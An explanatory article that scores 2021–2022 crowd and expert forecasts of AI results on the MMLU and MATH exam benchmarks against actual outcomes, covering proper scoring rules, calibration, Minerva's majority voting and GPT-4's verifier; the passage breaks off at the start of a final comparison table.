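# Forecasts of AI Progress on Exam Benchmarks, Scored Against What Happened

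## What the exam benchmarks measure and how a forecast is scored

An exam benchmark is a fixed set of questions, taken from exams for people or written in the same style, that researchers use to test AI systems. The score is a single percentage that anyone can look up later, so it is well suited to forecasting. Since 2020, crowds, professional forecasters, AI researchers and bettors have made many forecasts of these scores, and some were far off. A paid crowd predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. It was 50.3%, according to *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher who commissioned the forecasts.

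A 38-point miss is large on any test, but how large depends on what a point on this test represents and how confident the forecasters said they were.

### MMLU

Many of the early forecasts concern MATH or a broader test called MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources online, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. Here is an invented one in the style of the economics sets:

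> A city caps rents below the level at which the number of flats on offer equals the number tenants want. What follows? (A) A surplus of flats. (B) A shortage of flats. (C) A rise in the average rent. (D) A fall in the number of tenants looking for a flat.

For each multiple-choice question, the system is usually given up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new one. The option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The reasoning is not marked, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as knowing the answer.

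Random guessing scores 25%, and in September 2020 most systems did little better. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored within about one percentage point of chance. The largest version scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-and-answer sets, scored 48.9%.

Guessing alone earns about 25%, so low scores overstate how much a candidate knows. If a candidate knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-3's 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and a score of 67.5% corresponds to knowing 57%. This is a simplification, since real systems partly know many answers, but it gives the right conversion, with ten points of MMLU score equal to about thirteen points of knowledge. Scores on individual subjects also vary widely around the average. GPT-3 got 69% on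 US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores for comparison. They measured the first, 34.5%, by testing crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated the second, 89.8%, for experts. For the exams that the test drew on, they used the score of a human candidate at the 95th percentile (about 87% for the medical licensing questions), and where they had no such figure they made what they call an "educated guess". No single person would score 89.8%, which is closer to what a committee with one top candidate per subject would score.

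### MATH

MATH followed in March 2021. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American school competitions and set 5,000 of them aside as the test. There are no options to choose from. An invented problem of middling difficulty:

> How many positive integers below 200 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?

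There are 66 multiples of 3 and 39 multiples of 5, and the 13 multiples of 15 appear in both lists, so the answer is 66 + 39 − 2 × 13 = 79. A candidate who subtracts the overlap only once gets 92 and receives no marks. A program compares the final answer with the key, ignoring the working and any harmless differences in form (1/2 and 0.5 count as the same). Guessing on MATH would score roughly zero.

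The best score at launch was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with extra training on mathematics exercises. The largest GPT-3, more than a hundred times bigger but without that training, scored 5.2%. Size seemed to help very little. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and found that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; the largest GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) to reach 40%. They concluded that real progress would take new algorithms. Their extrapolation was in effect a forecast, but it held only if nothing except size changed.

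They also gave 20 problems, drawn at random from the test, to each of six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and the others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the students who solved 18 was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who lost marks only through arithmetic slips. The range of 40% to 90% has since become the usual human comparison for MATH, sometimes with errors. For example, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence about whether experts had anticipated language models describes all six as computer science undergraduates, but the lowest scorer was a PhD student. The baseline also rests on little data, so a student whose true rate is 40% could easily score anywhere between 20% and 60% on 20 problems.

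Still, the comparison with the six students helps put the opening numbers in context. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was far below the weakest student's score, but the actual score of 50.3% was higher than that student's and lower than the other five.

### Why scores near the top are hard to read

Some MMLU questions are flawed, so even a model that makes no mistakes might score below 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 people recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, against the original sources where possible. From this sample, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error.

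That figure covers every kind of fault, not only wrong answer keys. The key is wrong in 1.42% of questions, more than one option is right in another 1.54%, no option is right in 0.62%, and the remaining 2.91% have unclear wording or garbled options. Faults are more common in some subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had faults, including 33 with the wrong key, apparently because software had misread a textbook. Excluding the faulty virology questions raised the score of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 57% to 93% and its rank from 16th to first.

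A perfect candidate on a test like this would lose the wrongly keyed questions, about half of those with two right options, and about three quarters of those with no right option, where any pick matches the key one time in four. On the unclear questions, it might lose nothing or might do no better than chance. This gives a rough practical ceiling of 95% to 97%, though a system that had memorised the faulty key from leaked copies of the test could beat it. Once the best systems are within a few points of that ceiling, the next score that forecasters are trying to predict depends partly on errors in the test.

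Faulty questions also make the comparison with experts less reliable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 86.4%, against an estimated 89.8% for experts. But the expert estimate is based largely on real exams marked with the examiners' own answer keys, while GPT-4 was tested on MMLU's copies of the questions, which contain errors. The 3.4-point gap is smaller than the share of faulty questions, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether GPT-4 was below expert level on this material.

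The early forecasts were still wrong. For June 2022, the crowd expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Both scores are in the middle of the scale, where labelling errors do not explain a ten-point gap.

### Forecasts as probability distributions

Forecasters had to predict the state of the art, meaning the best score that any eligible system had credibly reached by a given date. A resolution rule, written in advance, defines which systems and results count. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a set of questions on a public forecasting site, has typical rules. The system must not have trained specifically on MMLU data, and the result must appear in a paper or an official announcement by 30 June of the year in question, though the system itself need not be public. Because the answer is the best score so far, it can stay the same or rise but can't fall, and a single laboratory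 can raise it suddenly.

A useful forecast of a record like that is more than one number. The forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the possible scores, some of it on 50%, more on 57%, a little on 75%. Several summaries of that spread come up again and again:

- The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. "The crowd predicted 12.7%" refers to a central figure of this kind.
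- A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes will contain the result with probability 90%, usually with 5% left over on each side.
- The outcome percentile, which nobody can know until the result is in, is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. A value of 50 means the result hit the median. A value of 99 means the forecaster had given only a 1% chance to a result that high.

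Steinhardt applied the last of these to his own forecasts in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). He reported that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had guessed slightly high on MATH and somewhat low on MMLU, and neither result should have shocked him.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen. Over many questions, about 90% of results should fall inside the 90% intervals, and the forecast percentiles where the outcomes land should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Somebody who knows nothing about the subject can be calibrated by always giving an enormous range. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore also consider sharpness, which is how tightly the forecast concentrates its probability. They describe the aim of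 forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. In practice, people tend to make their forecasts too sharp. In Steinhardt's experience, most novices don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be.

### Paying for honesty

A contest that rewards accuracy needs a formula that turns a distribution and a result into a reward, and the obvious formulas go wrong. Zhang and Ding give a simple example in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting course. A forecaster who says snow has probability *p* earns *p* points if it snows and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying so but 0.60 for claiming 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

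A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Write S(P, y) for the reward when the forecast is P and the result is y, and S(P, Q) for the average reward that a forecaster with true beliefs Q expects from announcing P. The rule is proper, in Gneiting and Raftery's definition, if

$$S(Q, Q) \ge S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, then, announcing anything other than one's real beliefs lowers one's expected reward. The best-known example is the logarithmic score,

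$$S(P, y) = \log p(y),$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened or, for a quantity like a test score, the density of probability at that value. (Some textbooks flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty.) For the believer in 60% snow, honesty now earns −0.67 on average, while a claim of 90% earns −0.98 and a claim of 100% risks minus infinity. Only the probability at the actual result matters. A forecaster gets no credit for having put a lot of probability close by.

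The Brier score, the other proper rule in common use, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In its usual form, the largest possible penalty on a yes-or-no question is 1 point, whereas the log score's penalty for giving the correct outcome a 0% chance is infinite, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

Anna and Boris are two invented forecasters who are both asked about MMLU. Both have a median of 57%, and both forecasts are bell curves to keep the arithmetic simple. (A careful forecaster would use a lopsided curve, since the record can't fall.) Anna's curve has a standard deviation of 3 points, so her 90% interval runs from about 52% to 62%. Boris's has a standard deviation of 8 points, so his runs from about 44% to 70%. The result is 67.5%.

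Anna's and Boris's medians were both 10.5 points too low, so by that measure they did equally badly. But Boris put about 2.1% of his probability on each point of the scale around the actual result of 67.5%, and Anna put about 0.03%. Taking the natural logarithms of these probabilities gives Boris a score of −3.86 and Anna a score of −8.14. The difference of 4.28 means that Boris gave the result about 72 times as much probability as Anna did.

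A narrow forecast like Anna's can be reasonable. She would have beaten Boris by 0.93 if the result had been 58%, and she scores better than he does whenever the result is within about 4.5 points of 57%. Her forecast will often gain a little over his and occasionally lose a lot, so it is the better choice only if the large losses are as rare as she expects.

### Wrong centre or too narrow

Anna's forecast was biased, because its centre was too low, and overconfident, because its spread was too small for the size of her errors. Boris's forecast was also centred too low, but it was only slightly overconfident. A third forecaster, Clara, made a forecast as narrow as Anna's but centred on 65%.

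| Forecaster | Median | 90% interval | Outcome percentile | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 57% | 52.1% to 61.9% | 99.98 | −8.14 |
| Boris | 57% | 43.8% to 70.2% | 90.5 | −3.86 |
| Clara | 65% | 60.1% to 69.9% | 79.8 | −2.36 |

In hindsight, moving Anna's curve would have improved her score more than widening it. But moving a curve requires knowing which direction to move it, while widening it only requires admitting that the forecast might be wrong.

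Overconfidence and bias call for different repairs, and it takes a run of questions to tell them apart. A single result at the 99.98th percentile could come from a forecaster who is right on average but far too sure, or from one who always guesses low. Over many questions, overconfidence without bias leaves results outside the intervals on both sides. Bias puts most of them on one side of the median, even if none is a dramatic miss. For example, ten independent results in a row at around the 80th percentile would all lie inside the 90% intervals, but a forecaster whose medians were right would see ten straight results above the median only about once in a thousand runs.

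Forecast errors on MMLU and MATH may not be independent, because one better language model can raise the record on both in the same month. Two results above forecast in the same year are therefore weaker evidence of bias than two such errors on unrelated questions would be.

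## The 2021 Hypermind contest on MMLU and MATH

The 12.7% forecast for MATH came from a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned the contest in 2021. His blog post of 18 August, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), described the first forecasts, and the contest accepted entries until the end of September. Steinhardt says the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a $147,180 contract with the platform in March 2021 but doesn't name this contest, so the sum may have covered other work.

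There were six questions. Two concerned the computing power that different countries and organisations would use for AI, and the other four asked for the state of the art on a benchmark:

- MATH, the competition problems.
- MMLU, the multiple-choice exams.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries, with slight alterations designed to fool the system.
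- Something Something v2, a set of short videos of people handling objects, in which the system has to recognise the action.

For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Steinhardt quoted the eligibility rules in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). On MATH, a system could write out its working before answering and could train on anything except the test problems, including the 7,500 problems outside the test set. The MMLU rules matched the Metaculus rules described earlier, which excluded systems trained specifically on MMLU data. Both benchmarks had the same requirements for publishing a result. Steinhardt would settle doubtful cases on MATH, and a public leaderboard would settle them on MMLU.

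The quoted rules don't mention calculators. A co-creator of MATH, commenting under *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, said the questions assumed systems wouldn't have one. With a calculator or a short program, a system can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand candidates until one fits, which is not the skill the problems are meant to test.

Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, that averages about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. The June 2022 forecasts paid less because later dates had larger prizes. Of the $30,000 for all six questions, $3,000 was for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. If the six questions shared the 2022 money equally, participants would have earned an average of $7 or $8 each for their June 2022 MATH forecasts.

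### What people expected in 2021

In August 2021, the best score on MATH was still the 6.9% from its launch. The crowd expected progress to speed up each year, with central forecasts of 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

Steinhardt thought this forecast was startlingly optimistic. He wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and very impressed by one that solved 80%. The crowd's trend pointed to about 80% by 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. He decided that the forecasters were probably right and he was wrong, and raised his expectations for the next four years of AI progress.

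Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest and published his forecasts, thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a contest that anyone could enter. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd did on both exam benchmarks and described MATH as extremely challenging.

Little record remains of the forecasters' reasoning. Lifland complained at the time that the question pages had very little discussion. He blamed the fixed prize pool, since forecasters who shared good arguments were helping their competitors. Steinhardt also said he would like to know how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers.

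Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH, had given a reason for pessimism by estimating that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, which they called "impractical". They assumed that scores would keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Two of their published results roughly reproduce the estimate. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, so a fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> multiplied by 10<sup>26</sup> is about 10<sup>35</sup>.

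Steinhardt's group had also tried having models write out a solution before giving the answer, but this lowered accuracy. Someone who followed the research closely in 2021 therefore had evidence that neither larger models nor writing out solutions would help much. According to Steinhardt, at least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

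### The results for June 2022

*AI Forecasting: One Year In* compares the crowd's central forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Crowd's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Result outside |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Result outside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Result inside |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Result inside |

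Two of the four results, those on the language benchmarks MMLU and MATH, fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The crowd did reasonably well on the two vision benchmarks, although both results were towards the edges of its distributions.

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that robustness to adversarial images was the only area where progress was slower than forecast, since he regards robustness as a safety property. But the result was 3.8 points below the forecast, inside the interval, and came from one test, so it is weak evidence of whether safety research in general was falling behind.

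The crowd expected the top MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022. DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, passed that within about ten weeks of the contest closing, scoring 60.0% in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla then scored 67.5% in March 2022 with a quarter as many parameters, and that was still the highest score at the end of June.

The progress the crowd expected on MMLU depends on the record as of August 2021, for which there are two figures. Lifland gave it as 49.8% when he made his forecasts. The table in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* includes a score of 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. That entry is dated 22 July 2020, before the MMLU paper appeared, so the date must be for the model, not the test result. It doesn't show whether the 53.9% was public by August 2021, and the result's eligibility would depend on what the extra training data contained.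 The table doesn't explain Lifland's figure either, since its next-best score from 2020 is UnifiedQA's 48.9%.

The crowd's forecast was 10.4 points too low from either starting point, but the choice of starting point changes how large the error looks relative to the expected gain. From 49.8%, the crowd expected a gain of 7.3 points, and the actual gain was 17.7, about two and a half times as much. From 53.9%, it expected 3.2 points, and the actual gain was 13.6, more than four times as much.

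### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced on 30 June 2022. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) write that Minerva had the same basic design as earlier language models and no access to a calculator. They remark that people often expected mathematical reasoning to need external tools, a significant advance in model design or "a more profound paradigm shift".

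Google started with PaLM, a general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the technical paper on Minerva. The team then trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Much of this material had been hard for earlier models to learn from because standard software for cleaning web text often strips out mathematical symbols and formatting. Without its exponents and fraction bars, an equation can become meaningless. The team kept the notation intact, and after this training the model scored 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem.

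Minerva also wrote out its working. Its prompt included several problems with step-by-step solutions, and it solved each new problem in the same style, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar method harmful a year earlier, but they had tested it on much weaker models, and a model that makes an error at almost every step gains nothing from taking more steps.

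The rest of the gain came from majority voting, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Minerva produced 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differed, and the most common final answer counted as its answer.

Suppose a model gets the right answer, 79, in 35% of its attempts at the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5. In another 15% it subtracts the overlap only once and gets 92, in 10% it doesn't subtract the overlap at all and gets 105, and its other mistakes are scattered over many numbers. With one attempt, it will probably be wrong. With 64 attempts, 79 will get about 22 votes and 92 about 10, so the model will almost always be right. Voting works when there are many ways to go wrong and no single mistake is more common than the right answer. If the model got 92 more often than 79, voting would make it wrong more often than a single attempt would.

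Because only the final answer is marked, Dyer and Gur-Ari also checked how often a smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, reached the right answer through bad reasoning. They put the rate below 8%, so these false positives can't account for most of the improvement.

Increasing size alone had done little to raise scores. The straight-line trend that gave 10<sup>35</sup> parameters for a score of 40% predicts about 10% for a model as large as PaLM, which scored 8.8% before the extra training. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models behind the trend had been trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had had no such specialised training. Even so, the pessimistic trend was roughly right about the effect of size, and the forecast failed because other things changed too. Size also mattered more once a model had been trained on mathematical text. The full Minerva scored about 7 points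 higher than the 62-billion-parameter version, while the trend predicts only 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size.

### If Google had waited a day

Google announced Minerva on 30 June, the last day the contest counted results. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence.

If Google had published on 1 July, the official record on MATH would have been far lower, at 6.9%, the same as in March 2021. Dyer and Gur-Ari give that figure as the previous published record. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would then have been 5.8 points too high, and forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics in the contest's first round.

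That conclusion would also have been misleading. The Minerva team tested davinci-002, an existing OpenAI model from the GPT-3 line, and it scored 19.1%. A model that could beat the crowd's forecast therefore existed before Minerva, but nobody had published its score. The state of the art in a contest like this is the best result laboratories have reported, which can be well below what their models can do.

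The 38-point miss is therefore a poor measure of the crowd's error, because so much of it depends on one date. How much earlier Minerva's score arrived than the crowd expected is a more informative measure, because a day's delay would have made no real difference to it. The crowd forecast 52% for June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early.

### Whether the contest was a fair test

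Steinhardt considered several reasons why the forecasts might have been less accurate than people could manage. One was that a few dollars per forecast doesn't pay for much research, and some participants may have spent only minutes on a question.

Another was Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. When Lifland made his forecasts, he said he wanted nearly all of his distributions to be wider, and he asked in his notes on MMLU why the maximum standard deviation was so low. The limit also differed between questions for no reason he could see.

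This objection is serious for MMLU. If the crowd's forecast had been a bell curve centred on 57.1%, a standard deviation of 6.3 points would have put 67.5% inside the 90% interval. That curve is wider than Anna's in the earlier example but narrower than Boris's. In a comment on *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Lifland estimated a chance of about 40% that the cap had made the difference for his own MMLU forecast, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's.

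The MATH forecast is much harder to fix by widening it. A bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to include 50.3% in its 90% interval, and it would then put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. Forecasters needed a lopsided distribution, with most of the probability on slow progress and a long tail above it. For example, a forecaster could put 85% of the probability near a score of 12% and spread the other 15% evenly between 20% and 70%, to allow for a breakthrough. The median would still be about 12% or 13%, but the upper end of the 90% interval would be 53%, just above Minerva's result.

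Metaculus let forecasters combine curves in this way, and Hypermind didn't. But Lifland, who called his prediction "quite poor", conceded that the better tool would probably not have prevented the miss. He hadn't used the full width that Hypermind allowed for MATH in 2022, and he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any shape.

A cap on width also doesn't explain why the centre was so low, and may even have raised it. Under the log score, a forecaster who has to use a bell curve of fixed width does best by centring it on the probability-weighted average of the scores he considers possible. If he thinks a large jump is unlikely but possible, that average is higher than his median. If Hypermind's scoring rule worked similarly, such a forecaster had a reason to enter a central figure above his median.

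A third possible excuse is that the participants didn't know enough about AI. Hypermind's regular forecasters mostly deal with geopolitics, and Steinhardt later wrote that they seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or else hadn't tried hard. A participant who commented under *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record on each benchmark, which is generally useful but may have kept less informed people's forecasts close to that number.

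Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast that avoided all three problems. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The 60 to 70 Hypermind participants shared twice that amount for four years of MATH forecasts. Samotsvety entered its forecast in Elicit, which allowed a distribution of any shape.

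Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group saw only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher than this in 2026. Because a record can't fall, the forecast implied at most the same chance of such a score by June 2022, and presumably a much smaller one. Well-paid specialists with a better tool were therefore surprised too. Their forecast covered only MATH, though, so it doesn't address the complaint about the cap on MMLU.

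Steinhardt also argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. He had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. But this comparison is a guess, because nobody had asked those colleagues for numerical forecasts in advance, and people may be more careful with written forecasts than in casual conversation.

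One reader of Steinhardt's post cited a precedent that forecasters could have used at the time. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Few people had tried MATH by mid-2021, so a similar jump was conceivable. The reader thought that even a score of 80% should have had a probability above 5%, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

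### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The 2021 crowd also underestimated MATH at the later dates. The official result for June 2023 was 69.6%, against its forecast of 21%.

Two scores could count as the June 2024 result, both from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model specialised in mathematics. Wccftech's *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You* relays Google's figures of 80.6% with one attempt per problem and 91.1% when a selection method picks the answer from 256 attempts. In March 2025, Metaculus displayed the figure 91.1 beside its own version of the MATH question, but didn't make clear whether this was a result or a forecast. The difference in method could matter because in 2023 Steinhardt disqualified a score higher than 69.6%, as the method for choosing among attempts had been trained on data that the rules excluded. The crowd's forecast of 31% was about 50 points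 too low if only the single-attempt score counts, and about 60 points too low if the 91.1% score counts.

The best evidence for 2025 comes from a Metaculus question. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked forecasters to predict the record by 1 January 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. If that score also meets the Hypermind rules, the record on 30 June 2025 was at least 94.8%.

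| Date | Crowd's forecast in 2021 | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | 80.6% or 91.1%, depending on eligibility |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | Probably 94.8% or higher |

The record rose by 43 points in the first year and 19 in the second, and by 2025 it had little room left to rise. The crowd had expected the opposite pattern, with small gains at first and the largest between 2024 and 2025.

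An exact figure for June 2025 is harder to give. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which copied the Hypermind rules, closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to resolve two months later, but Metaculus still listed it as unresolved in mid-October. The final median forecast was 97.2%. By then, some of the highest reported scores, including one of 97.3%, were on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. Scores on the subset are a good guide to a system's level, but the forecasters were predicting scores on the full 5,000-problem test.

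The MMLU records for June 2024 and June 2025 can't be lower than 86.4%, the result Metaculus recorded for June 2023. Both were therefore at least 29 points above the 57.1% that the crowd had expected for the contest's first year. Faulty questions make a score much above 97% unlikely without memorised answers.

As for Steinhardt's "wild" idea of 80% on MATH by 2028, the record passed that level by the end of 2024 at the latest.

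## The 2022 forecasts for June 2023

After the first round of the contest, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to publish forecasts, and on 17 July 2022 he published his. He predicted the record scores on MMLU and MATH as of 30 June 2023 and explained in detail how he arrived at each number. He based the forecasts on a one-hour meeting of his research group, whose members listed considerations, looked up facts, made estimates and revised them after discussion. Hypermind's paid crowd and the Metaculus crowd answered the same two questions that summer.

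### Forecasting MMLU

Steinhardt began with the pace of past progress, counting only few-shot results, where a model gets no preparation for the test beyond the solved questions in its prompt. These scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022. The pace ranged from 0.8 points a month between October 2020 and December 2021 to 2.5 points a month in the following winter. He settled on 1.2 points a month, which is also the average over the whole period (23.6 points in 20 months).

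On many benchmarks, scores rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Steinhardt thought researchers had already made enough attempts at MMLU that the quick early gains were over, so he expected only a mild slowdown, to 75% of the earlier pace. That gives 1.2 × 0.75 × 12 = 10.8 points over the next year.

He then looked for gains that were already within reach. Chinchilla had the best overall score, but Minerva was much better on the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It scored 75.0% on them, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain

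$$(75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 6.7 \text{ points},$$

which would take the record to 74.2%. Nobody had built such a model. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, so at least one of them would have to train something new, and Steinhardt put the chance of this at about 65%. The estimate also depends on majority voting. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Minerva scored 63.9% on these subjects with a single attempt per question, which would add only 3 points to Chinchilla's record.

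Steinhardt nevertheless treated 74.2% as the real starting point. Adding 5 points for other likely improvements gave 79.2%, while adding the 10.8 points from the slowed trend instead gave 85%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, between the two. The same reasoning with no slowdown gave 89%.

He also had to allow for a year in which nobody published a better model. He counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a given year is

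$$e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18.$$

In that case, he expected the record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%, so he put the 18th percentile of his forecast at 74%. He lowered the median slightly, to 82%, and put the 25th and 75th percentiles at 77% and 89%.

The trend of 1.2 points a month already includes whatever laboratories gained by borrowing from each other's models, so adding it to 74.2% may count some progress twice. The 18% is probably too high, because three of the six models appeared between December 2021 and April 2022, and at a rate of three a year the chance of none is only 5%. Double counting would make the forecast too high and overestimating the chance of none would make it too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

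### Forecasting MATH

The past trend was less useful for MATH, because the record had risen only once, from 6.9% to Minerva's 50.3%. Steinhardt estimated that a straight line through those two scores rises by 2.9 points a month and reaches 85% in June 2023. He guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of that speed, which gives 71%.

He also went through the ways another laboratory could improve on Minerva and estimated how much each would add:

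- A better way than majority voting to choose among attempts could easily add 8 points and might add 25. For at least 68% of the problems, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced a correct and soundly reasoned solution somewhere in its 256 attempts, but voting picked the right answer for only 43%.
- More training on mathematical text could add about 5 points. Google had stopped training the largest Minerva before it had gone through all the material once.
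- Better step-by-step solutions could add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10.
- A better-trained base model could add 4 points. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla implied that PaLM had seen too little text for its size, but retraining a model that large would be expensive, so Steinhardt thought this probably wouldn't happen.
- A larger model could add a couple of points, at considerable cost.

Steinhardt's estimate of the total allowed for the chance that some of these would not happen. His median for the total gain if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva was 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. That median also gives 71%. The agreement with the trend only mildly supports that number, because the assumed slowdown to 60% was a judgement the same people made in the same meeting.

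Steinhardt kept 71% as his median forecast for MATH after allowing a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then checked Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74%, and raised his own to 73%, so the two forecasts aren't independent. His final 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%.

### The results

GPT-4's 86.4% was still the MMLU record at the end of June. The best earlier score listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM.

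OpenAI also set the MATH record. On 31 May, a month before the deadline, its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a system built on GPT-4. The system's main new component was a verifier, a second model that evaluates the first model's solutions. Steinhardt had considered verifiers in 2022, because one had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But he doubted that a good one would be easy to build for problems as varied as those in MATH.

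For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. This verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with five steps at 95% each scores 77%. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%, so one bad step is usually enough to rule a solution out. GPT-4 attempted each problem 1,860 times, and the highest-scoring solution was right for 78.2% of the problems.

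Steinhardt disqualified the 78.2% score because Lightman and colleagues had trained the verifier on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, which the contest rules prohibited. They had done this to get enough training material, and they measured accuracy only on the remaining 500 problems, but a rule against training on the test set is easier to enforce without exceptions. The official record became 69.6%, apparently GPT-4's score with ordinary majority voting.

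The 69.6% also comes from only 500 problems, which Lightman and colleagues chose at random from the full set of 5,000. The score on a sample of that size could easily differ by 4 points from the score on the full set. Steinhardt's median was 3.4 points too high, and the choice of problems could explain the whole difference.

### How the three forecasts did

| | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 67.5% | 50.3% |
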